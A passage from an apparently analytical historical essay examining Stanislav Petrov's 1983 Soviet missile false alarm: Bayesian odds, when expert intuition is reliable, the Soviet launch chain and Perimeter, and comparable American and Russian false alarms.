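The conclusion about five missiles holds even if the assumptions change a lot. If the tension of 1983 had made an attack ten times likelier, at 1 in 1,000 that night, the chance of a real attack after seeing five missiles would still be only about 1 in 250. It would also be about 1 in 250 if the chance of an attack stayed at 1 in 10,000 but a real attack would show only a handful of missiles 10% of the time, to allow for missed missiles or a small strike on the Soviet leadership. Even a 1 in 100 chance of war that night, a risk that would make war almost certain within two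 years if it recurred every night, would leave the chance at about 4%.

The conclusion about hundreds of missiles is more sensitive to the assumptions. If 10% of false alarms showed hundreds of missiles, instead of 1%, the chance of a real attack would fall from 77% to about 25%. The 10% figure is plausible, because American screens had shown false attacks by thousands of missiles three years before. Still, reporting a false alarm would have been a terrible risk with a one-in-four chance of a full-scale attack.

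Petrov's strongest evidence was therefore the small number of missiles reported, which depended on how this particular error happened. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, a few clouds produced a few false detections. A different fault in the same system, such as a test program fed into the live computers, could have shown a massive attack. An equally intelligent officer applying the same rule, that a real attack would be massive, would then have had good reason to believe the warning.

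Petrov's estimate was very different from the one in the example. He told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50, and the Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015) also quotes him as having been "only 50/50". To reach 50-50 using the example's ratio of 1 to 90 for the number of missiles, he would have had to start from odds of 90 to 1 in favour of an attack. He may have started near there, since the computer had given its alert the highest rating and the crew had found nothing wrong with the equipment. More likely, he did not combine his reasons this way, and "50-50" meant that he didn't know.

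If Petrov really thought the odds were even, his decision rested as much on the harm each mistake could do as on the evidence. With even odds, it makes sense to call the alarm false only if a false report of an attack would do more harm than a missed one. If the odds of a real attack were 1 in 2,500, calling the alarm false is the better choice even if a missed attack would be two thousand times worse than a false report. He told Hoffman that he had not wanted to make a mistake, and he told the BBC that nobody would have been able to correct one. That was truer of a false report than of a missed attack, because if he had called a real attack false, radar would have shown the missiles about ten minutes later. The harm from that delay depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with the extra minutes.

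### When a professional's intuition deserves trust

"I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov told Hoffman, and the phrase became the headline. Psychologists have studied when such feelings are worth following. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying fire commanders and other experts whose quick decisions turned out well, while Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuitive judgements went wrong. They had expected to disagree, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they agreed on most of what mattered.

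They adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. One of their examples is a group of nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but careful interviews uncovered the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

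Such skill needs long practice with quick, clear feedback, in an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein write that without the chance to learn, a correct intuition can only be luck. They also warn that a confident feeling proves little, because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a bad one. Flimsy but repetitive evidence, like the thirty checks, makes people overconfident.

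Petrov's work met these conditions in part. Its technical side was regular, because sunlight, clouds and orbits obey fixed laws and a program makes the same error each time it gets the same input. He also had practice, from tuning Oko's software and from his regular shifts in the command centre. Feedback on false alarms was quick and unmistakable, since a real missile would have arrived within half an hour. By the BBC's account, Petrov knew after 23 minutes that the alarm was false.

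Oko had little history, however. September 1983 brought the first autumn equinox since the military had formally accepted the system for service, and according to Forden's reconstruction, the error depended on the season. Individual satellites had flown through earlier autumns, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Petrov had encountered this kind of glare before.

Petrov had never met a real attack. A duty officer could learn what faults and glare looked like on the screen, but no one could learn from experience how an American first strike would look different. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments whose feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and was repeatedly right, because he felt their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them. A warning centre was not wicked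 in that sense, since dismissing an alarm did not make it false. But the feedback there confirmed disbelief every time, so an officer who called every alarm false without looking would have had a perfect record, whether or not he could tell a real attack from a false one.

Kahneman and Klein also observe that professionals are usually expert in some parts of their work and not in others, which they call fractionated expertise. Petrov plausibly had expertise in how the detection programs behaved, but predicting whether Washington would attack belongs to a different field. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as a task in which experience does not produce skill, and a prediction about one night is only somewhat easier. Instructors had told Petrov what size of American attack to expect, and that information was only as good as Soviet intelligence.

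Petrov's expertise lay in the software, but the crew's check of the software and equipment found no fault. His most convincing reason for judging the alarm false came instead from lectures on American strategy.

Petrov's remark that the alert was suspiciously clean resembles expert intuition, because Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of true expertise. Someone who has watched thousands of ordinary readings may sense that one is wrong before he can say why. But Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers cannot expect people to explain their own decisions accurately. Petrov may have had the feeling first and found reasons for it later, or he may have reasoned his way to doubt within seconds and remembered the doubt as a feeling.

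### Reasoning or guesswork

The claim that Petrov guessed rests mainly on his own words, which changed as other writers repeated them. Hoffman wrote that Petrov recalled deciding partly on a guess. Russia Matters later called it an "educated guess". According to a note that *Peace Magazine* printed beside the article by Forden and his colleagues, he made his judgment "largely on a guess".

Hoffman's version is the most useful because, right after mentioning the guess, he explains that Petrov had learned to expect a massive attack and saw only five missiles. The guess was evidently an inference from the number of missiles, the same inference that most affects the result in the Bayesian example. Petrov seems to have called it a guess because he could not verify it, but a person can reason well without being able to verify the conclusion, as weather forecasters and doctors do every day.

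The shift in his reasons gives better grounds for doubt. In 1999 he stressed that there were only five missiles and that radar had not confirmed them. The BBC's 2013 article puts the suspiciously strong alert first and omits the argument that five missiles were too few. Journalists cut interviews, so the omission does not mean he had abandoned that argument. But a historian with only the 2013 article would explain the decision differently from one with only the 1999 interview.

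Petrov's success is weak evidence of skill. He correctly judged a false alarm to be false, which signal-detection researchers call a correct rejection. Someone tossing a coin would have done the same half the time, so one correct answer can at most double the odds that he was skilled rather than guessing. An officer who dismissed every alarm by habit would also have been right, so the success can't distinguish him from a skilled one. To tell them apart, an examiner would need to show the same officer a real attack, or a convincing simulation of one, and see whether he called it real. No published account describes Petrov taking such a test.

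Petrov's reasons are better evidence about his skill than the fact that he was right. Together they justified his conclusion, and they would have justified it even if the missiles had been real. He used a relevant fact about American strategy, gave some weight to the empty picture although it had none under the protocol, and knew that his conclusion was uncertain. He reasoned well under pressure and happened to have an easy clue, but that is not the same as a trained ability to tell real attacks from false ones. No one in either country had the experience to acquire that ability.

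*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* ends by remarking that operators are not much help if they cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The other officers who might have been on duty had presumably heard the same lectures as Petrov, so they had the same clue, but he doubted that they would have used it. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. The Sun Journal calls him a military engineer trained in Kiev, which makes the contrast less sharp than he described.

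If Petrov was right about his colleagues, he differed from them in his willingness to contradict the system rather than in his ability to read it. Podvig, who doubts that Petrov prevented a war, told Korducki that the decision took "courage and guts", because the Soviet military was fiercely proud of its computerised warning system and its hierarchy was rigid. An officer could understand that five missiles made no sense and still report an attack, because the protocol required it and nobody would have blamed him. Petrov told the BBC that none of his superiors would have objected if he had passed the alarm on as genuine.

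## Would the Soviet Union have launched if Petrov had confirmed the alarm?

The Soviet Union probably would not have launched, although there is better evidence about Soviet procedure than about how frightened people would have followed it. If Petrov had reported the attack as real, three higher headquarters would still have had to believe the report. The country's leaders would then have had to make Soviet missiles ready to fire and order a launch before any warhead had exploded. Podvig argues that Soviet plans ruled out the last step, but some Soviet officers and engineers who had worked on nuclear forces remembered the plans differently when an American researcher interviewed them in the early 1990s.

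### The chain above Serpukhov-15

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division in the Third Early-Warning Army, whose other divisions ran the radars. According to Podvig's 2025 paper, Serpukhov-15 sent warnings to the army's command post, which added its own assessment and forwarded both to the Main Command Centre of the Air Defence Forces, a separate service in the Soviet military. That centre reported to the Central Command Post of the General Staff, the only place where an officer could start the procedure for a nuclear response. The army's command post was the lowest level at which anyone could compare satellite and radar reports.

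The computers sorted alarms by size into a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Podvig is unsure how the system passed on each kind. Officers at the higher centres may have had to confirm an alarm before it went further. Or the most serious alarms may have gone straight to the General Staff, as the one in September 1983 apparently did, and the officers' assessments may have followed.

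A General Staff duty officer who accepted the warning would have contacted the leaders by conference call over Kavkaz, a secure network. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, though he has no reliable information about the exact list. In 1983 those men were Andropov, Ustinov and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

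Podvig describes the leaders on the call sending their decision through portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" called Cheget. Andropov may not have had one yet. Andrian Danilevich, a general who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, said the military first brought several people into the decision and created the briefcase "later on", but he gave no date. His interview is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull that collected interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers.

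### The preliminary command

In normal peacetime conditions, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent the preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later launch order, presumably by releasing safety locks. In a crisis the General Staff could probably raise the forces' readiness by itself, but it could not send the preliminary command without the leaders. When a reader of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project asked whether a general secretary could have skipped this stage and simply ordered a launch, Podvig answered that, as he understood it, there was no shortcut.

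According to Podvig, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But that standard gave no protection against leaders who authorised a launch by mistake.

Podvig does not think the leaders would have found it very hard to give the preliminary command, because it did not launch any missiles. They would then have waited. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, explained the wait in handwritten notes that Podvig translated. The leaders would use the minutes between the satellites' warning and the first impact to choose and prepare a response, but they could order the launch only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

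Even then, Soviet leaders could choose not to fire. Khromov told Podvig that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as a probable accident and not responded. Danilevich described the same reluctance to Hines. Soviet officials publicly threatened to answer any American nuclear weapon with their full force, but in reality, he said, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

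Geography was one reason for this caution. The United States had warning radars well forward of its own territory, while the Soviet Union had none and detected incoming warheads late. In Podvig's view, the satellites could independently confirm an attack but could not give the leaders more time. Soviet designers therefore built a procedure that required no irreversible decision before the first impact.

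### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions risked letting the first American warheads kill everyone entitled to order a response. The Soviet military prepared for this with spare command centres and extra communication channels. One channel, Perimeter, used command rockets that would transmit the launch order directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only after its officers confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.

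Many writers call this system Dead Hand, which suggests a machine that could fire the arsenal after everyone in charge had died. Witnesses contradict one another about whether such a machine ever worked. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that it was in place, and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that it was not switched on and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

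Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave a different history in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*. He said his team had designed the automatic trigger and two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the machine he later described as finished.

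Danilevich also said that the military had rejected the idea because automation could start a nuclear war by accident. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that several other witnesses believed the trigger was in service for use in crises. Some accounts fall in between. Rijmenants (2010), drawing on an interview with Vitalii Kataev of the Communist Party's Central Committee, writes that the sensors could launch a command rocket only after leaders had released a no-fire block at the centre. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, repeats a version in which the system gives the decision to one person in a hidden bunker.

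The most useful evidence is a 1985 Central Committee document published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the committee's Military Industry Department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. He would hardly have written this if such a system had been running in 1983. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never built one and that Perimeter only transmitted orders. Even Perimeter's command rockets may not have been ready at the time of the alarm. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a launch from Kapustin Yar on 13 November 1984, followed about 40 minutes later by an ICBM launch from a silo in Kazakhstan, which looks like a test of the system. Korobushin, however, said that the Soviet Union had developed a way to order missile launches from the air as early as 1977.

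Perimeter could not by itself have started a war in response to Petrov's alarm, whatever its operational status. The sensors that Korobushin and Surikov described responded to the effects of nuclear explosions, such as radiation, and sunlight on clouds over Montana produced none of these effects in the Soviet Union.

### Podvig's case

Podvig's strongest argument is that Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers disagreed over which missiles to build, and the government set up a high-level commission to settle the dispute. The commission recommended preparing to absorb an attack and then retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the planners expected many of their own missiles to survive. Podvig also cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15%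 of mobile launchers would survive an attack, which would still be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that expects to be able to retaliate after an attack is under less pressure to fire its missiles before it loses them.

In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing for launch from under attack. It hardened its missiles so they could fly through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions, and Khromov told Podvig that the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the previous decade. The spending supports Podvig's view, because missiles launched before the first impact need little such protection. But a cautious planner who hoped to launch on warning might also have paid for it as insurance.

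Podvig (2003) argued in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the warning system was badly suited to launch on warning. Its satellites could detect missiles launched from American soil but not from submarines, and its radars did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west. The designers meant it to detect a massive attack, which could not have slipped past every sensor. They did not think it had to deal with a small attack, because the surviving forces would be more than enough to retaliate. The September 1983 alarm, which reported five missiles, was a kind of warning that the planners had not thought it necessary to act on.

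Podvig also argues that someone above Petrov would have recognised the mistake. He called this "certain" in a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project and "likely" in 2025. "Likely" is the better word, because he also wrote in the 2022 post that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were prepared to treat the alarm as real. This is weak support because no record from those centres is public and Petrov's correct report reached them within minutes. A false confirmation from him would have had some influence, because he was the officer closest to the data and the people above him had no other source of information until radars could detect any missiles.

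Podvig thinks that if everyone had believed the alarm, the worst result would have been a preliminary command. That command would have prepared the forces to launch and given the reserve command post its conditional authority, so an unrelated nuclear accident combined with a communications breakdown could have been far more dangerous than usual.

### The case that a launch was possible

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, held that the Soviet system of 1983 was primed for rapid retaliation. Popular accounts often go further. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) states that the word "LAUNCH" on Petrov's screen was an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. If Podvig has the procedure right, that claim is false, because a computer at Serpukhov-15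 had no power over the missile forces.

In a passage that a reader quoted to Podvig in 2006, Blair described radio stations near Moscow that could launch communications rockets, which could in turn launch nearly all the Russian missiles without human intervention. Podvig agreed that missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews, but he denied that this amounted to an automatic response. Both can be right, because we can infer little about how quickly leaders would give a launch order from how quickly missiles would obey it.

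Korobushin is a harder witness for Podvig to answer, because he had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He told Hines that the main aim had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed his side had achieved it. He also gave a timetable:

- The satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact.
- The radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed.
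- The leaders could then take more than ten minutes to decide.
- Their order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and missiles could be ready within 60.

If the decision had taken ten minutes, the missiles would have had a little under three minutes to spare. Korobushin called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, the term that Khromov had defined as a launch after the first explosions. One of them may have been wrong about the rule, or Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do while Khromov was describing what the leaders would permit. Podvig concedes that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning, though he thinks that using it would have been extremely risky.

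Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their own systems could survive an attack and respond. This contradicts the confidence that Podvig attributes to Soviet planners. Burr and Savranskaya, however, write that pre-emption was never part of official doctrine and that Brezhnev, Andropov's predecessor, renounced it in 1980. They also find that Soviet defence leaders came to emphasise launch on warning more, although Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had forbidden his officials even to discuss it.

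Danilevich remembered that the General Staff had considered launching immediately on the first sensor reports but found this "problematic", partly because flocks of geese had caused false warnings. In response, it adopted a procedure that required several people to decide. His account supports Podvig's claim that Soviet commanders distrusted their sensors, but the procedure was a safeguard on launch on warning, not a ban on it.

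The disagreement about the rule matters less for Petrov's alarm than it seems to:

| Account | What leaders waited for before ordering a launch | What they would have had in September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Khromov and Podvig | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | No explosions |
| Korobushin | Radar confirmation, about 14 minutes before impact | No radar confirmation |
| Launch on the satellites' report alone | A satellite alarm that the chain of command accepted | Five reported missiles |

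On Korobushin's timetable, the radars should have confirmed a real attack about 16 minutes after the first satellite alarm, and that night they would have found nothing. Both he and Khromov describe a system that would not have launched in that case. The gap in northern radar coverage weakens this conclusion a little, because an officer who knew about it could not have taken an empty radar screen as proof that the five missiles did not exist. But leaders who insisted on positive confirmation would still not have had it. To launch, they would have had to act on the satellite data alone, and neither man said that the leaders planned to do so.

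### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

The tension of 1983 is the best remaining argument that the Soviet Union would have launched, because frightened leaders can abandon a plan. The National Security Archive reports that in June 1983 Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of war through miscalculation. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner. Tom Nichols, a former professor at the US Naval War College, described the year to Korducki as "an ongoing war scare".

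Kataev's testimony is the most specific. He told Hines that his department of the Central Committee regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had organised night shifts so somebody was always on duty. The Soviets usually expected a crisis to come before any nuclear war, so in a calm year officers had a reason to doubt a sudden alarm. An official who believed the crisis had already begun had less reason to doubt it.

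In April 1983 American naval fighters flew over Soviet bases in the Kurile Islands, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet Union dismissed air-defence officers for failing to respond. It then kept its Far Eastern air-defence units on maximum alert through the summer. An officer above Petrov who remembered those dismissals might have hesitated to reject an alarm that Serpukhov-15 had confirmed.

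Historians disagree about how real the Soviet fear of an American first strike was. Some have called the episode a "war scare that wasn't". The National Security Archive rejects that description and points to military reactions to NATO exercises, and to Operation RYAN, a KGB programme whose agents had reporting on Western plans for a first strike as their "main objective". *The 1983 Soviet War Scare*, a study of the programme, judges the fears genuine "even if exaggerated". It cites Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington. When an interviewer asked whether Andropov had really believed in an American first strike, Dobrynin told him to look at the telegrams Andropov had sent to his intelligence officers abroad.

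Maloney (2016) gives a reason to be cautious about this literature. He writes that scholars have worked through the Cuban missile crisis and are drawn to the 1980s partly because they would like to find another event that came as close to disaster. Much of the debate is also about NATO's Able Archer exercise, which took place in November, after Petrov's alarm.

Soviet fear of an American first strike seems well established. Burr and Savranskaya report that virtually all the Soviet interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing one. But this does not show that Soviet leaders would have fired on an unconfirmed warning. Danilevich recalled that by 1981 the General Staff had firmly concluded that nuclear use would be a catastrophe, and that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to make a nuclear decision. Dread of nuclear war can give leaders a motive to believe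 that an attack is under way, but it also gives them a motive to demand proof before they respond.

### What evidence would decide the matter

Nobody ever tested what the General Staff would do with a false alarm that the duty officer had confirmed. Other false alarms reached the General Staff without setting off the launch procedure, but the published accounts describe none that the warning centre confirmed at a time as tense as 1983.

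The log of the Central Command Post for that night would show whether the duty officer had begun to call the leaders, and the standing instructions of 1983 would show whether he and they could order a launch before any explosion. Records of exercises would be more useful still, because they would show what the leaders practised. Korobushin's version would be much more credible if the leaders had repeatedly ordered launches as soon as the radars confirmed an attack, whereas Podvig's would be hard to dispute if they had always waited for simulated explosions. The log would also settle the date of the episode, which a semi-official Russian history mentioned by Podvig places in July 1983, though he thinks this may be an error.

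Until such records appear, arithmetic can show how much the popular story requires. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, a launch would still have required five steps. The army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have had to accept the alarm, and the leaders would have had to send the preliminary command and then order a launch with no explosion to justify it. For a launch to be more likely than not, each step would have needed a chance of about 87%, given that the earlier ones had already happened. If each chance had been 50%, the chance of a launch would have been 1 in 32, or about 3%.

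Podvig would put the probability of the last step far below a half, which would make the overall chance of a launch much smaller. Even a 1% risk would have made Petrov's call extremely valuable. But that is far lower than Orlando's claim that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have launched, and the evidence does not support the third claim in the popular argument, that a launch would probably have followed without him.

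### Launch postures since 1983

The link between an officer's confirmation and a launch may be stronger now. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against its territory or its allies. In November 2024 it extended this to reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons that attack through air or space. Podvig notes that the text does not explicitly require the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

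He accepts that this wording clearly allows launch on warning, but he doubts that it shows what Russian commanders would do. A government can publish such a statement to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. The geography that made launch on warning unattractive to Soviet planners has not changed, and he thinks the basic procedure probably hasn't either. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) saw "absolutely no reason" to believe that current strategies had dropped launch on warning. Podvig thought Putin seemed to describe a launch on warning when he said in an interview that Russia's attackers would "simply perish", though Podvig was skeptical of the remark.

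The United States has had an option to launch on warning since the late 1970s. The National Security Archive reported in 2019 that successive administrations had kept it despite persistent criticism that it could lead to an accidental war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have usually played the option down and stressed the advantages of retaliating after an attack, which would allow more time to analyse the situation. But they have kept the ability to do both. The Carnegie Endowment warns that cyberattacks could now also cause a false alert.

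Podvig thinks false alarms would definitely become more dangerous if Russia moved to launching on warning, but nobody outside the Russian command knows whether Russia's leaders would still wait for an explosion before launching.

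## How typical was the 1983 case among nuclear false alarms?

About a dozen false or misleading warnings of nuclear attack between 1960 and 1995 are on the public record, and none led to a launch. In most of the other cases that historians can reconstruct, officers recognized the mistake by comparing the alarm with data from other sensors, which showed no attack. In 1983, Petrov had to judge the alarm before any radar could have detected a missile.

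### How often American officers judged alarms

The best counts of nuclear false alarms come from the United States, where two senators investigated the warning system after a run of false alarms in 1980. The system's four main command posts were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. When a sensor detected a possible missile, duty officers at the four posts joined a conference call, the missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, they moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began the first steps to protect American forces. The next stage, a missile attack conference, would have added the president.

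Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give these totals:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences included calls that officers held because someone had repositioned a sensor, so their number is a poor measure of danger. The second row is a better one. American duty officers assessed a possible threat about twice a week and almost always settled it at the lowest level, so rejecting alarms was an ordinary part of their job.

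They did not usually have to rely on intuition, because the system provided independent confirmation. Hart and Goldwater call the pairing of satellites and radars a fundamental feature of the design. All four posts received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their officers could compare two displays of the same supposed attack.

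### Faults in computers and communication lines

Some of the most alarming warnings did not come from the sensors. On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet strike, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Forden reports that launch crews for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, which had detected nothing. Eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded that it was false.

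Forden and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* both attribute the NORAD false alarm to a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this account. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had requested a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of money.

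Petrov's best argument, that a real attack would be massive, would not have worked that morning because the simulation showed a massive attack. Its realism made the false alarm more convincing. The officers rejected the alarm because the satellite and radar data did not match their screens.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less realistic. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs it minute by minute from declassified documents. At about 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first report, SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC had the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles,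 followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Even so, 24 minutes after the first report, the Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first report. The senators say the late conference was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, since the officers could have closed the incident much earlier.

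A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the alarm. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error that was alarming the other posts.

The same equipment had already failed on 28 May, when false missiles appeared at two posts for about six seconds. Nobody called a conference, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The error came back on 6 June while NORAD was running the system in its 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The display conference ended four minutes after the first false reading, but SAC took another 13 minutes to stand down.

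These episodes are Podvig's main evidence that having a person in the loop guarantees little. The officers had contrary data, and by 6 June they knew the equipment was faulty, but they still worked through their checklists. He thinks it might have helped if the checklist had included the option "I don't trust this thing".

The episodes are weaker evidence about irreversible decisions. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, and their crews need minutes to get away, so starting the engines makes sense even if an attack is very unlikely. The crews could shut the engines down again, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Officers who follow a checklist for a reversible precaution might demand much better evidence before recommending a launch.

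In an older alarm, apparently separate checks failed together. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, describes an early morning in late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when a signal board at SAC indicated trouble at the two radar stations that watched for missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado and found those lines dead too. An enemy might well have begun by destroying both. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack, but General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered his alert bombers to the runways. Communications returned after about four minutes. Backup lines should have made such a failure impossible, but they all ran through the single point where the fault occurred.

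Training and calibration data also caused Soviet false alarms. In January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander demonstrated the system by running its combat computer in training mode without telling his division or the early-warning army. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. According to Podvig, the army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were a real missile. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

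Podvig takes both Soviet cases from published histories, and he does not say how the army's command centre found the mistake in 1978. A telephone call to the radar site might have been enough, because the commander there knew he was running a simulation. Petrov telephoned the same command centre in 1983, so the 1978 case is some evidence that it could reject an alarm from one of its own units.

### Real objects that looked like attacks

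Other alarms began when a sensor detected something real. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack.

The closest American parallel to Petrov's decision came on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was called at four in the morning. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) writes that one of three West Coast radars had reported a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence". The radar predicted that it would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have opened a higher-level call to Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact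 time was passing.

Like Petrov, this officer departed from his instructions while a machine indicated a small attack with high confidence. But he had other radars to consult. The first radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes remaining.

The order in which the sensors reported could also reveal a false alarm. On 21 June 1978 a computer error at a radar that normally detected missiles late in their flight set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) wrote that he had thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because other sensors should have detected the missiles first.

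In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened another conference. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, and the officers had to work out what it meant.

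Russian officers faced a similar problem on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain why a Russian radar could have mistaken it for a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. When the rocket came into view, its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's first stage would. Its top stage had about the right speed and height, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the right point. It was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route American ICBMs would take to Moscow, so it could have been a missile meant to blind the radars with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth.

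Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues infer from the condition of the early-warning satellites at the time that they must have reassured the leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields. The satellites could not have ruled out an attack by submarines in the Pacific.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Forden and his co-authors, including Podvig, accepted in 2000 that he had been directly involved, but by 2025 Podvig doubted it. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

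| Alarm | What the system reported | How long the doubt lasted | What ended it | How far the alert went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, late 1961 | Trouble at two radar stations, dead telephone lines | About 4 minutes | Communications returned | Bombers moved to runways |
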